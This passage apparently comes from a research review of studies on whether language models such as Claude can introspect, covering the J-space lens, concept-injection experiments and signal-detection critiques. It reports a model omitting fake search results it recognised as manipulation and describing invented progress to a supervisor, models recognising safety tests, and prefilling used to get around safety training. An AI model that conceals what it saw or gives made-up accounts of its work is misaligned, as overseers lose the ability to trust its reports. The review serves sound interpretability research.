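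Asking an agent about a property of its earlier work can itself bring that property into the J-space, and the agent can then report it correctly. A correct report therefore doesn't show that the agent could have reported the property while it was working.

Even if a word is in the J-space during a task, the model's behaviour may not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight passages whose language was obvious but not named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. After they swapped it for "French", the model identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked, and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

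So the report depended on one representation of the language, while the choice of language for the continuation depended on another. The report is normally accurate because the two agree. But even a report based on an internal state may not reflect the state that controlled the behaviour. When an invoice agent says it focused on the error message, its report could likewise depend on "error message" being available in its J-space, while other representations of the message, or of the code, determined the fix.

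### Contents that stay unspoken

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude will report what is in its J-space if asked what it is thinking about. The experiments support this mainly for single concepts, when the prompt asks for one. A model may not volunteer these contents.

Gurnee and colleagues examined a safety test in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside those results. The model's reply left the results out and described invented progress in interpretability instead. A supervisor reading the reply would not have learned what the search had returned, or that the model had apparently recognised the results as an attempt to manipulate it.

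In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to choose between goals such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. The researchers then began its answer with the option it had previously rejected. Right after this opening, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, far more than when they began the answer with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. A model's report can therefore leave out content that was ready to be reported.

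### How much fits at once

Global workspace theory predicts that contents compete for a small amount of room and that entry is abrupt. Gurnee and colleagues tested for an abrupt transition with deliberately ambiguous input. They used forty sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and sixteen pairs of country names. In place of one country's input vector, or embedding, they gave the model a blend of two:

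$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation moved from the one for country B alone towards the one for country A alone. In early layers, it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the layers, where the J-space begins to have meaningful contents, it stayed close to the activation for country B and then switched abruptly to the one for country A. With the most ambiguous blends, the activations on individual trials mostly matched the one for either country, with few in between.

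The J-space part of the activation switched more sharply than the rest, and in somewhat earlier layers. But the rest switched too, so a sharp switch is not unique to the J-space. A simpler explanation than competition for a workspace is that the later layers may treat a blend as the nearest familiar word, since models don't normally receive blended embeddings.

The capacity of the J-space depends on whether one counts lens vectors or ideas. At a typical position, about 25 lens vectors are active, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Many of these vectors belong to the same idea. For example, after Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark", its J-space contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

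Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those it had already read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list was present after the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering each item. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour removed most of the animals.

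Two tasks can also interfere with each other. While copying a sentence, the model could keep both citrus fruits and farm animals in its J-space, often at the same token. When it did a sum while thinking of citrus fruits, the answer and the fruit rarely appeared at the same token. The answer reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the sum was the only extra task.

These limits apply to what is ready at a single position. Attention heads can retrieve more from earlier positions, so an agent's report could mention many things that were never in the J-space together. Gurnee and colleagues show that the task affects which contents enter the J-space, but they have not identified the mechanism that selects them.

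### Whether "thinking" and "focused" amount to a model of attention

While the model copied the sentence about the painting and concentrated on citrus fruits, the lens showed fruit and, in the middle layers, also "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". These words describe what the model was doing with the concept, as an attention schema would. Gurnee and colleagues note that such words appeared in earlier layers than the concept itself, as if the model first represented that it was performing a mental task and then the result.

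A simpler explanation is that the words came from the prompt. The experimenters had told the model to concentrate on something, and "focused" describes that instruction just as well as it describes the model's processing. A schema should also change with the model's actual attention. If an experimenter removed "orange" but left the instruction in place, a representation of the instruction would still contain "focused", but an accurate attention schema should change to reflect the failure of attention. It is also not known whether "focused" helps keep "orange" active, as it should if the model uses it to control attention.

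A more relevant test looked at unwanted thoughts. When the experimenters told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying the sentence, both "bridge" and "damn" appeared in the lens. Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of such trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept.

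These words could mean that the model monitors its own failure. But the forbidden concept appeared in the lens on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The assistant model may have learned to associate such instructions with failure, whatever happens in its activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure causes the words. They also say that explicit descriptions of the model's own processing are not typical of the J-space, and that the J-space may contain only first-order representations in a more accessible form.

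### Reports of experience

Language models sometimes describe having experiences. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these descriptions depend on the J-space. They asked Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness while removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position in the first third of the J-space's layers. Opus 4.6, also one of the models tested, graded the answers for experiential language using three yes-or-no questions.

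The experiential language largely disappeared from the answers of Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models still wrote fluently about their processing, but their language was more detached and mechanical. The ablation had a smaller effect with direct questions such as "What's it like to be you, right now?" Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Without the ablation, "thinking" was among the top ten lens words at 58% of the position and layer combinations the experimenters checked, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%.

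Ablating the J-space also changed how the models described other people's experiences. When asked to describe how someone feels on opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years, the ablated models wrote something closer to a log of events. In stories, the ablation reduced experiential language but only slightly lowered the graded quality. The J-space seems to support vivid writing about experience in general, so the ablation does not show that a model's account of its own experience describes anything in the model. The result is also less surprising than it may seem, because a lens vector for "feeling" is by definition one that makes the model more likely to say "feeling" later.

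In 2025, Cameron Berg, Diogo de Lucena and Judd Rosenblatt found that prompting GPT, Claude and Gemini models to keep focusing on their own processing consistently led them to report subjective experience. In a Llama model, they also altered features, which are directions in the activations that researchers label by the texts that activate them. Weakening features associated with deception and role-play made claims of experience more common, and strengthening them made such claims rarer.

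That is weak evidence that models are being deceptive when they deny having experiences, because a prompt about sustained self-focus resembles the openings of many human texts about meditation and consciousness, and a model could continue it in the same style without examining anything. The feature labels may also be wrong, since the texts in which a feature is active can be misleading about what it does. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature in Claude that was active in technical and scientific prose. A researcher might have labelled it "technical exposition", but its lens words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". Weakening it reduced how often the model recognised an artificial safety test as a test, from 28 of 50 runs to 10. A feature labelled "deception" might likewise do something other than make the model lie.

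Both studies identify internal conditions that change how often a model talks about experience. Researchers have no independent measure of that experience, so they can't establish that such talk is accurate.

### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Anthropic invited commentaries on the research, including one by Dehaene and Naccache. They judge the J-space by two abilities they think a conscious machine would need. The first is global availability, the ability to select a piece of information and use it flexibly for many purposes. The second is self-monitoring, the ability to gather information about itself and include it in its reasoning.

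They consider the first requirement met, mainly because Gurnee and colleagues looked only for representations the model could report and found that it also used them for reasoning. In one test, a single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

They call the evidence for self-monitoring preliminary. It includes words in the J-space about the model's honesty and about being tested. They recommend checking whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge, and regard the appearance of "damn" as a first result of this kind. Self-monitoring matters more for self-reports than global availability does, because a model with only global availability could name a concept it was using but might have no information about how it was using it.

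They say that ignition, the abrupt entry of a content into the workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated". The experiment with blended countries, which Anthropic added after their first draft, supports a sharp transition, but they did not withdraw that judgement. They also thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. Later experiments with lists reduced that difference.

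Two further tests came from their suggestions. One used sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants and the Louvre, which implies France. When the experimenters removed the implied concept from the early layers of the J-space, the model could still name the country. But when they asked it to name a country the sentence was not describing, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often as before. So the early J-space representation helps the model avoid an obvious answer but isn't needed to give that answer.

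The other test used sequences of words in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents made it harder for the model to complete a sequence when other words separated these two, but not when they were adjacent. In people, linking events across a gap appears to require awareness, so Dehaene and Naccache see this as a promising direction.

Their assessment is valuable because they know the theory well, but it isn't independent. The results support their own theory, and they discussed the work with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising the paper, partly in response to their questions. They also expect the question of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand how conscious information is processed, but many philosophers disagree.

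### Limits of the method and of the evidence

The lens can show only concepts that can be written as a single token. When a model represented blackmail, the lens showed "black", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 common words, including multi-token ones, and it recovered intermediate concepts about equally well whatever their length. But this version sometimes showed the final answer too early, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

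A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. If the lens shows "focused", "error" and "user", the model might represent that it is focused on an error the user made, or that the user is focused on an error. This difference is essential for a self-report, because only the first is about the model's own attention. The model's internal contents may have a structure that distinguishes the two, but the lens does not show it.

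In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the lens vectors for number words. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts. They also can't tell whether the first third of the layers has no reportable contents or the lens fails to read them. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that the model could not have reported something.

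The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the models they studied, and Lindsey, whose criteria for introspection appear throughout this debate, supervised the project. The experiments required access to Claude's internal activations, so outsiders can't repeat them on the same models. Anthropic has released its code and many of the prompts, and it worked with Neuronpedia, a website for examining neural networks, on a demonstration that applies the lens to open models. Anyone can use the demonstration to inspect readouts from those models, but it isn't an independent replication because it comes from the same collaboration. An independent test would need to repeat the comparisons between the J-space part and the remainder on open models, with clamping, and check whether the large difference persists.

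## Reports of concepts planted in the model's activations

Gurnee and colleagues tested only whether Claude could name a planted concept. Lindsey's original experiment is harder because the model must first say whether a concept was planted. The best model missed the planted concept on most trials, but no production model claimed a detection in 100 control trials. Researchers still disagree about what the successful trials mean.

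### One trial, step by step

Suppose the planted concept is bread. Much as Gurnee and colleagues later did, Lindsey takes the activation at one layer just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for 100 other words:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h_w$$

The subtraction removes whatever the requests have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread.

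The test itself is a short conversation. The experimenter introduces himself as a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and says he will do so on half of the trials. After an "Ok" from the model, he asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" From the line break before this question, the software adds the vector to the residual stream at every position *t*, including the positions of the model's own answer:

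$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Lindsey tried injection strengths (α) of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the network, always injecting the vector into the layer it came from. The experimenter's words are the same in a control trial, so they contain no hint of bread.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answers. An answer succeeds only if it is coherent, and if the tested model claims to detect an injected thought and names bread or something closely related. The tested model must make this claim before or while naming the concept. An answer fails if the tested model mentions bread and then concludes that bread must be the injected thought, because it could have inferred this from its own text.

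These rules correspond to Lindsey's four criteria. Requiring the model to name the right concept tests accuracy, comparing injected trials with control trials tests grounding, and the rule about order tests internality. Asking whether there is a thought at all provides indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

### How often Claude models succeeded

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best combination of layer and injection strength that Lindsey tried, which was a strength of 2 in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. He ran only 50 trials for each combination, so this result is compatible with true rates from about 11% to 33%, and that range doesn't account for selecting the best combination.

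The absence of false alarms is just as important, because a model that was guessing would sometimes have claimed a detection in the control trials too. Claude Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1. The other Claude models did worse, with no clear link between their results and their general ability. Base models often claimed detections in control trials, and none named planted concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms. So training after the base-model stage affects how readily a model claims a detection, and a low success rate may partly reflect caution.

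The results also depended on the type of vector. Among five categories of words, Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had no effect until they were as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as normal ones, but the words the model named, such as "Pennsylvania" and "mirror", followed no discernible pattern.

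The model also did much better when the prompt explained the experiment. When Lindsey instead asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the planted concept. An agent whose activations someone had altered would therefore be unlikely to mention it unprompted.

### Planted thoughts, text and intentions

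Planting the concept "bread" in a model might work like a hallucination, making the model process its input as if it contained that word. To test this, Lindsey planted a concept on the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as one about a clock ticking. In one run he asked what word the model thought of when reading the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence. Every Claude model he tested gave both the planted word and the correct sentence much more often than chance. The Opus models succeeded substantially less often when he left out the instruction to answer immediately.

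This experiment tests accuracy and grounding. It also tests internality, because the answer was at most five tokens long, so the model had little earlier output to infer it from. But it doesn't test for a metacognitive representation, because a model asked for a word can translate the active concept into one. The two questions came in separate runs, so the model never had to distinguish the thought from the text within one answer. The result shows that both the thought and the text remained available to the model, and that the question determined which one it used.

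The experiment with the out-of-place word "bread" tests something closer to ordinary behaviour. The experimenter writes ("prefills") the word as the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model disowns it, unless the experimenter has also planted the concept in its activations during the preceding sentence. In Lindsey's two controls, planting a different concept did not have the same effect, and on the question about intention, neither did planting the right concept after the prefilled word. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had contained before the word appeared.

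In this case the evidence of grounding comes from a false report, in which the model claimed to have intended a word that the experimenter wrote and made up reasons why it had come to mind. The experiment also supports internality, but it gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation, since the model might only need to compare the word with an earlier prediction. The effect was strongest just over halfway through the network and absent at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

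In his last experiment, Lindsey had the model write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The model's activations resembled the vector for that word more closely when he told it to think about the word than when he told it not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling the model to do so. The model made no report, so the experiment tests none of the four criteria. It concerns control of internal states, which he says may not require introspection.

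### Whether injection just makes "yes" more likely

Adding a large vector to a model's activations might make the model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey checked for this by planting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" and "Are you a human?" The model did not say "yes" more often.

The online post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that this check can miss a bias. It describes experiments on 14 open models and measures logits, the scores a network gives to each token before it converts them into probabilities. If "yes" and "no" are the only options and *d* is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", then

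$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose injection raises *d* by 4 on every question. If the question is whether penguins live at the North Pole and the model is very sure they don't, *d* might start at −10. The shift then raises the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.25%, which is too small a change for an experimenter to notice by counting answers. If *d* starts at −2 on the question about injected thoughts, the same shift raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

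The post therefore compares the shifts in *d* itself. Averaged over all the models, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards "yes" than answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" The size of the shift depended largely on where the model started. Injection pushed the model a long way towards "yes" when it had strongly favoured "no", but had less effect when it was nearly undecided. The post attributes this to injection making the model less certain, which moves *d* towards zero.

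If so, injection should push confident "yes" answers towards "no". The post tests this by reversing the questions, asking the model whether the Earth is round, for example, or whether the trial was a control. In several models, the factual answers moved towards "no", as predicted. But Mistral-123B moved towards "no" on the control-trial question and not on the factual ones, as would be expected from real detection, while Qwen-14B did the opposite.

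The models also differed widely from the average. In Qwen-1.7B, injection raised the log-odds of "yes" by 4.14 more on the detection question than on the factual ones, which multiplies the odds by about 63. In OLMo-7B, it raised them by 2.79 more on the factual questions. The post therefore gives good reason not to treat a "yes" as proof of detection, but it doesn't show that no model detects injections.

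A loss of certainty also can't account for all of Lindsey's results. If injection only moves *d* towards zero, "no" remains the more likely answer. But Opus 4.1 reported the planted thoughts in Lindsey's example transcripts, which he generated at a sampling temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Something must therefore have moved *d* past zero.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Their measurements disagree with the post's. On plain questions with the answer "no", injection made "yes" less likely relative to "no". On the detection question, it often raised the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers by a factor of 10 to 1,000, even when the model went on to answer "no". Later layers suppressed the signal. Lederman and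 Mahowald measured these ratios inside the network, while the post measured the final output, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Qwen did show a narrower bias. When asked whether another model had received an injected thought, it said "yes" at many layers as often as it did about itself. The researchers then concentrated on layers where this was rare. At one of these layers and a high injection strength, Qwen still claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections more often than it made any of these claims, so the bias does not explain the whole effect. But none of Lindsey's 20 control questions mentioned injection, so a similar bias could have contributed to Claude's results too.

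The model might claim to detect a planted thought only because doing so lets it talk about the planted concept, such as bread. Lindsey tested this by telling Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention bread without claiming a detection, but it still detected the planted thought in 18% of 50 trials.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

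In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the models detected injections far more often than they named the injected concept correctly. Qwen's detection rate, among answers coherent enough to count, ranged from 4% to 54% depending on the layer, but it named the right concept on only 1% to 14% of trials. Llama's rates were 4% to 32% for detection and 1% to 13% for correct naming. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

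When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the experimenters had planted. Of the 4,733 times that Qwen claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, their wrong guesses would probably be close to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a typical word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when someone just says, "Name a word." In Lindsey's experiment, "apple" was also among the most common false alarms of the Opus 4 variant trained to avoid refusals.

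Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. They attribute correct naming to the vector, which is still active during the answer and makes the concept word more likely. When they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word, such as "Bread", Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 18 percentage points but its detection rate rose by at most 11, with no false alarms. When they stopped the injection just before the answer began, Qwen named the concept much less often, but its detection rate held up. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, possibly because the vector's effect takes time to outweigh the models' tendency to say "apple".

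*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar result from a simpler test. The experimenter planted one concept, such as masquerades, and asked whether the model detected a thought about that concept or about a different one, such as oceans. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to answer "yes" when the question matched the planted concept.

In a reply to the post, a researcher from another team objects that the vector should not stay active while the model answers. The researcher's team plants it in an earlier part of the conversation, removes it before the model replies, and says the model can still identify the concept. The researcher argues that only introspection on stored activations could explain this. That seems too strong, because an attention head could carry "bread" forward from the earlier positions and make the word more likely without the model representing bread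 as a planted thought. Naming a concept this way would meet the criterion of internality but not that of metacognitive representation. Lederman and Mahowald raise much the same problem with a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues.

Lindsey counts it as evidence when a model correctly names the planted concept, since he regards both detecting and identifying the concept as grounded in the model's internal state. But he finds it unsurprising that a model talks about a planted concept once it has noticed one, and considers the initial detection the more interesting result to explain. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), like Lederman and Mahowald, describes detection as far more reliable than identification.

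Detection must depend partly on what is planted, because Opus 4.1 detected abstract nouns more easily than other words and rarely detected random vectors. Some directions may disturb the later layers more than others, and the model may be detecting the size of the disturbance rather than its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then supply a plausible cause. If the same is true of agents, an agent's report that something is wrong deserves more trust than its explanation of what is wrong.

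### Planted concepts and manipulated prompts

Lindsey's experiment has only two kinds of trial, so "someone altered my activations" is true on exactly the same trials as "something here is unusual". Singh and colleagues added a third kind to separate the two claims. In these trials, they left the activations alone and put sentences such as "You are obsessed with sushi" in the prompt, which makes the model's state unusual without any injection.

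The test had two versions. In one, the model could answer only that there was or wasn't an injection. In the other, it could also say that the experimenter had manipulated the prompt.

| Model | Injection or nothing | Injection, manipulated prompt or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Few false alarms and many detections | Close to chance, with a preference for "injection" |
| Gemma-3-27B | Few false alarms and some detections | Mostly answered "nothing" |
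| Llama-3.1-8B | Few false alarms and some detections | Guessed on both kinds of manipulation |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reported an injection | Rarely reported either kind, and did not tell them apart |

When models had only two answers to choose from, those that detected injections also tended to classify manipulated prompts as injections. Llama-3.1-70B did well enough on Lindsey's version that it would count as more introspective than Claude, but it failed when it had to tell injections from manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues infer that the models respond to anything irregular. Results also varied with the wording of the instructions, and Gemma reproduced Lindsey's result with only one of the two wordings.

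There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. First, a reader with no access to the network could identify the manipulated prompts. A model that sees "You are obsessed with sushi" and can't say that someone has manipulated the prompt may not have understood the task, in which case its failure reveals little about introspection. Second, Singh and colleagues searched for the injection settings that worked best, and in Llama-3.1-70B these were in layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early is almost a change to the input, so it may be hard to distinguish from a different prompt. Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network, and no one has published this test on the Claude models he used.

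*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. It argues that a report meets Lindsey's criteria if it depends on an internal change through activity inside the network and isn't a direct translation of that change, even if the model detects only that something is odd. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar argument, that the vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

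Both sides could be right because they defend different claims. Singh and colleagues deny that models have shown a dedicated ability to monitor their own states. The other two papers defend the weaker claim that a report can depend on an internal event that a reader could not detect from the text. A supervisor could still use this weaker ability as an alarm, though a strange web page would also set it off.

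### Asking where the injection was

Some experimenters tell the model that there is an injection and ask where it is, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. In a test described in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), experimenters planted a vector on the tokens of one of ten numbered sentences and asked the model to complete a statement with that sentence's number. They repeated this with the injection in each of the ten positions, keeping the sentences the same. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, but the model was right up to 88% of the time. With a few combinations of concept, layer and strength, it was right on all 50 trials.

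A bias towards "yes" can't produce this result, and neither can translating the injected concept directly into an answer, since nothing about origami suggests "sentence 4". But the model did best with injections in early layers, where an injection again resembles a change to the input. Every trial also included an injection, so the model only had to pick the sentence that stood out most.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* adds the option of answering "none". Each prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the experimenters either plant a concept on one of them or plant nothing. They read the model's choice from its scores for the first token of the answer, so the model can't use its own text as evidence and no second model has to grade the answer. To make sure the model has not simply learned to associate a label with a position, they use digits, letters and number words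 as labels, and test each set in order and shuffled. The table gives the average over these six versions, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

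All three models did much better than the 10% expected from guessing the position, which is striking given how small they are. But the ability is fragile because it depends so heavily on the labels. With shuffled digits, Llama wrongly reported an injection on 87% of the trials without one. The averages also overstate how well the models do with an arbitrary concept, because the experimenters chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy and tested only concepts from the 300 that had worked best in an earlier round.

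When the experimenters injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, accuracy was below chance. This result bears on the objection that models detect any oddity, and it counts against a rule based on size alone. Singh and colleagues had pointed out that such a rule could detect injections without any monitoring, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters chose concepts that were easy to locate but didn't select the random vectors that way.

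In the other control, the experimenters replaced one of the tokens in the list with the concept word and planted nothing. The models seldom pointed to the word, so they were not just responding to the concept's meaning. But a word in a list of other words is hardly strange, so this control doesn't show that models can distinguish an injection from strange text. A more direct test would ask the same models, with the same injections, which item in the list seems most out of place. If they gave the same answers, locating an injection would not be evidence that they represent it as a change in themselves.

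### From planted states to ordinary ones

None of these detection results comes from a model released in 2026. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* appeared in September 2026, but its three models date from 2024 and 2025, and Lindsey's most recent model was Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025. Lindsey's two most capable models did best, so newer models may do better. They may also be harder to test, because their training text could include descriptions of his experiment, with its exact wording and examples of successful answers. False alarms in control trials would help reveal a model that was only imitating those answers, but not one that had learned to say "yes" whenever its state was unusual.

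It is also unclear whether success with planted concepts predicts accurate reports of ordinary states. Lindsey acknowledges that a concept vector may carry unintended meanings, and that models never encounter injections in training. The mechanism that detects injections must therefore have developed for another purpose, and he suggests that it might check whether activations fit their context. Such a mechanism would respond to a planted concept of bread during a conversation about neural networks. It would not respond when an invoice agent reads an error message and its activations represent that message, because those activations fit the context.

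The rates from these experiments could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for reports about normal work. An ordinary state might be harder to report because it doesn't stand out, or easier because models have had a lot of practice describing what a conversation is about. The J-space experiment in which Claude thought of a sport and then named it is closer to the ordinary case, because the experimenters swapped amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" that were already present.

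The prefilling experiment provides the best link between reports of planted concepts and reports made without injection. Even without injection, models disown a word prefilled into their replies, such as "bread". This ability is useful to them because people sometimes prefill replies to get around safety training. On its own, the disavowal could come from rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. The injection shows that Opus 4.1 also draws on what it had represented before the word appeared, and it presumably does so without injection too. The ability is limited to judging whether a word matches an earlier expectation. It could help an agent recognise a line in its transcript that it did not write, but it would not help the agent identify which parts of its input led to the lines it did write.

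## How the model produces a detection report

A model can fail to report a planted concept for two reasons. Either its later processing doesn't register the concept, or it does and the model still answers "no". A low detection rate doesn't show which of these happened. A better prompt might correct the second failure, but it cannot correct the first.

### Signal and threshold

Psychologists separate these two failures with signal detection theory. It assumes that each trial yields some amount of evidence, which varies at random, and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the usual formulas:

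$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

*H* is the hit rate, the share of injected trials with a "yes", and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of control trials with a "yes". The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.2) is −0.84. The sensitivity *d′* measures the distance between the average evidence on injected trials and the average on control trials. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive criterion means the observer is biased toward answering "no".

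In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 had a hit rate of about 20% and no false alarms in 100 control trials. Since *z*(0) is infinite, a common correction is to count half a false alarm, or 0.5%:

$$d' = -0.84 + 2.58 \approx 1.7, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.84 - 2.58) \approx 1.7$$

With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the model would have detected about 81% of the injections and raised false alarms on 19% of the control trials. So the low hit rate may be due as much to a strict threshold as to a weak signal. The calculation is rough, because a hit also required the model to name the concept and a false alarm did not. It also depends heavily on the correction. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, the model could still raise no false alarms in 100 trials, but *d′* would be only 1.0.

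*d′* and *c* also fail to separate sensitivity from bias when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is close to 0% or 100%. In a test described in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had generated a word pair or read it, and their hit rates were so close to 100% that both measures depended only on the false-alarm rate. In injection studies, when the false-alarm rate stays near zero, any rise in the hit rate raises *d′* and lowers *c*.

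A prompt that only makes a model more likely to say "yes" should shift the criterion and leave sensitivity unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this with a different task, in which models judged whether a text was AI-written. When the stated share of AI texts was raised from 20% to 80%, the criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to change in both conditions, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only 3 of them.

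### A signal behind a default "no"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a vector representing a concept into the middle third of the layers while the model processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They began its answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes". The text was identical with and without an injection, so the model could detect one only from activations stored from the earlier text.

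The injection alone raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. Treated as rates, these average probabilities give a *d′* of −2.75 + 2.88, or about 0.1, so the answer contained almost no information about the injection. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how stored activations carry information forward and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability of "yes" to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one, a *d′* of about 2.2.

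A lower threshold can't explain that change, because if *d′* had stayed at 0.1 while the false-alarm rate rose to 0.8%, the hit rate would have reached only about 1.1%. The document must have changed how much of the signal reached the answer.

Readings from inside the network support this. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to read word probabilities from each layer. Injected and control trials began to differ around layer 48, and the gap was widest in layers 58 to 62. The last two or three layers then removed much of the gap. Later layers had a similar effect in the two larger models that Lederman and Mahowald studied. A "yes" in a middle layer is an intermediate result that later layers may revise for many reasons, so it does not show that the model knows the answer and hides it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage unusual claims,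 that the training text may contain few examples of AI systems introspecting, or that the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations.

### Which prompts bring the signal out

The researchers crossed four ways of describing the intervention with six options for the accompanying document. They scored each combination by averaging accuracy on injected and control trials, so guessing would give 50%. The best combination, which scored 84%, asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and used meaningless filler text as the document. A prompt that falsely claimed the researchers had retrained the model's weights worked about as well as the true description, so the model apparently could not tell what kind of intervention had taken place. The salience question is also easier than it looks, because a model could answer it just by putting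 the active concept into words, as in the "love" example.

The document about introspection did not help every model. These are the scores for the accurate description of the intervention:

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 38% |

With the document, Llama claimed a detection on 97% of the trials without an injection, but its score implies that it did so on only about 73% of the injected trials. An evaluator who looked only at the hit rate would have considered that 73% a success.

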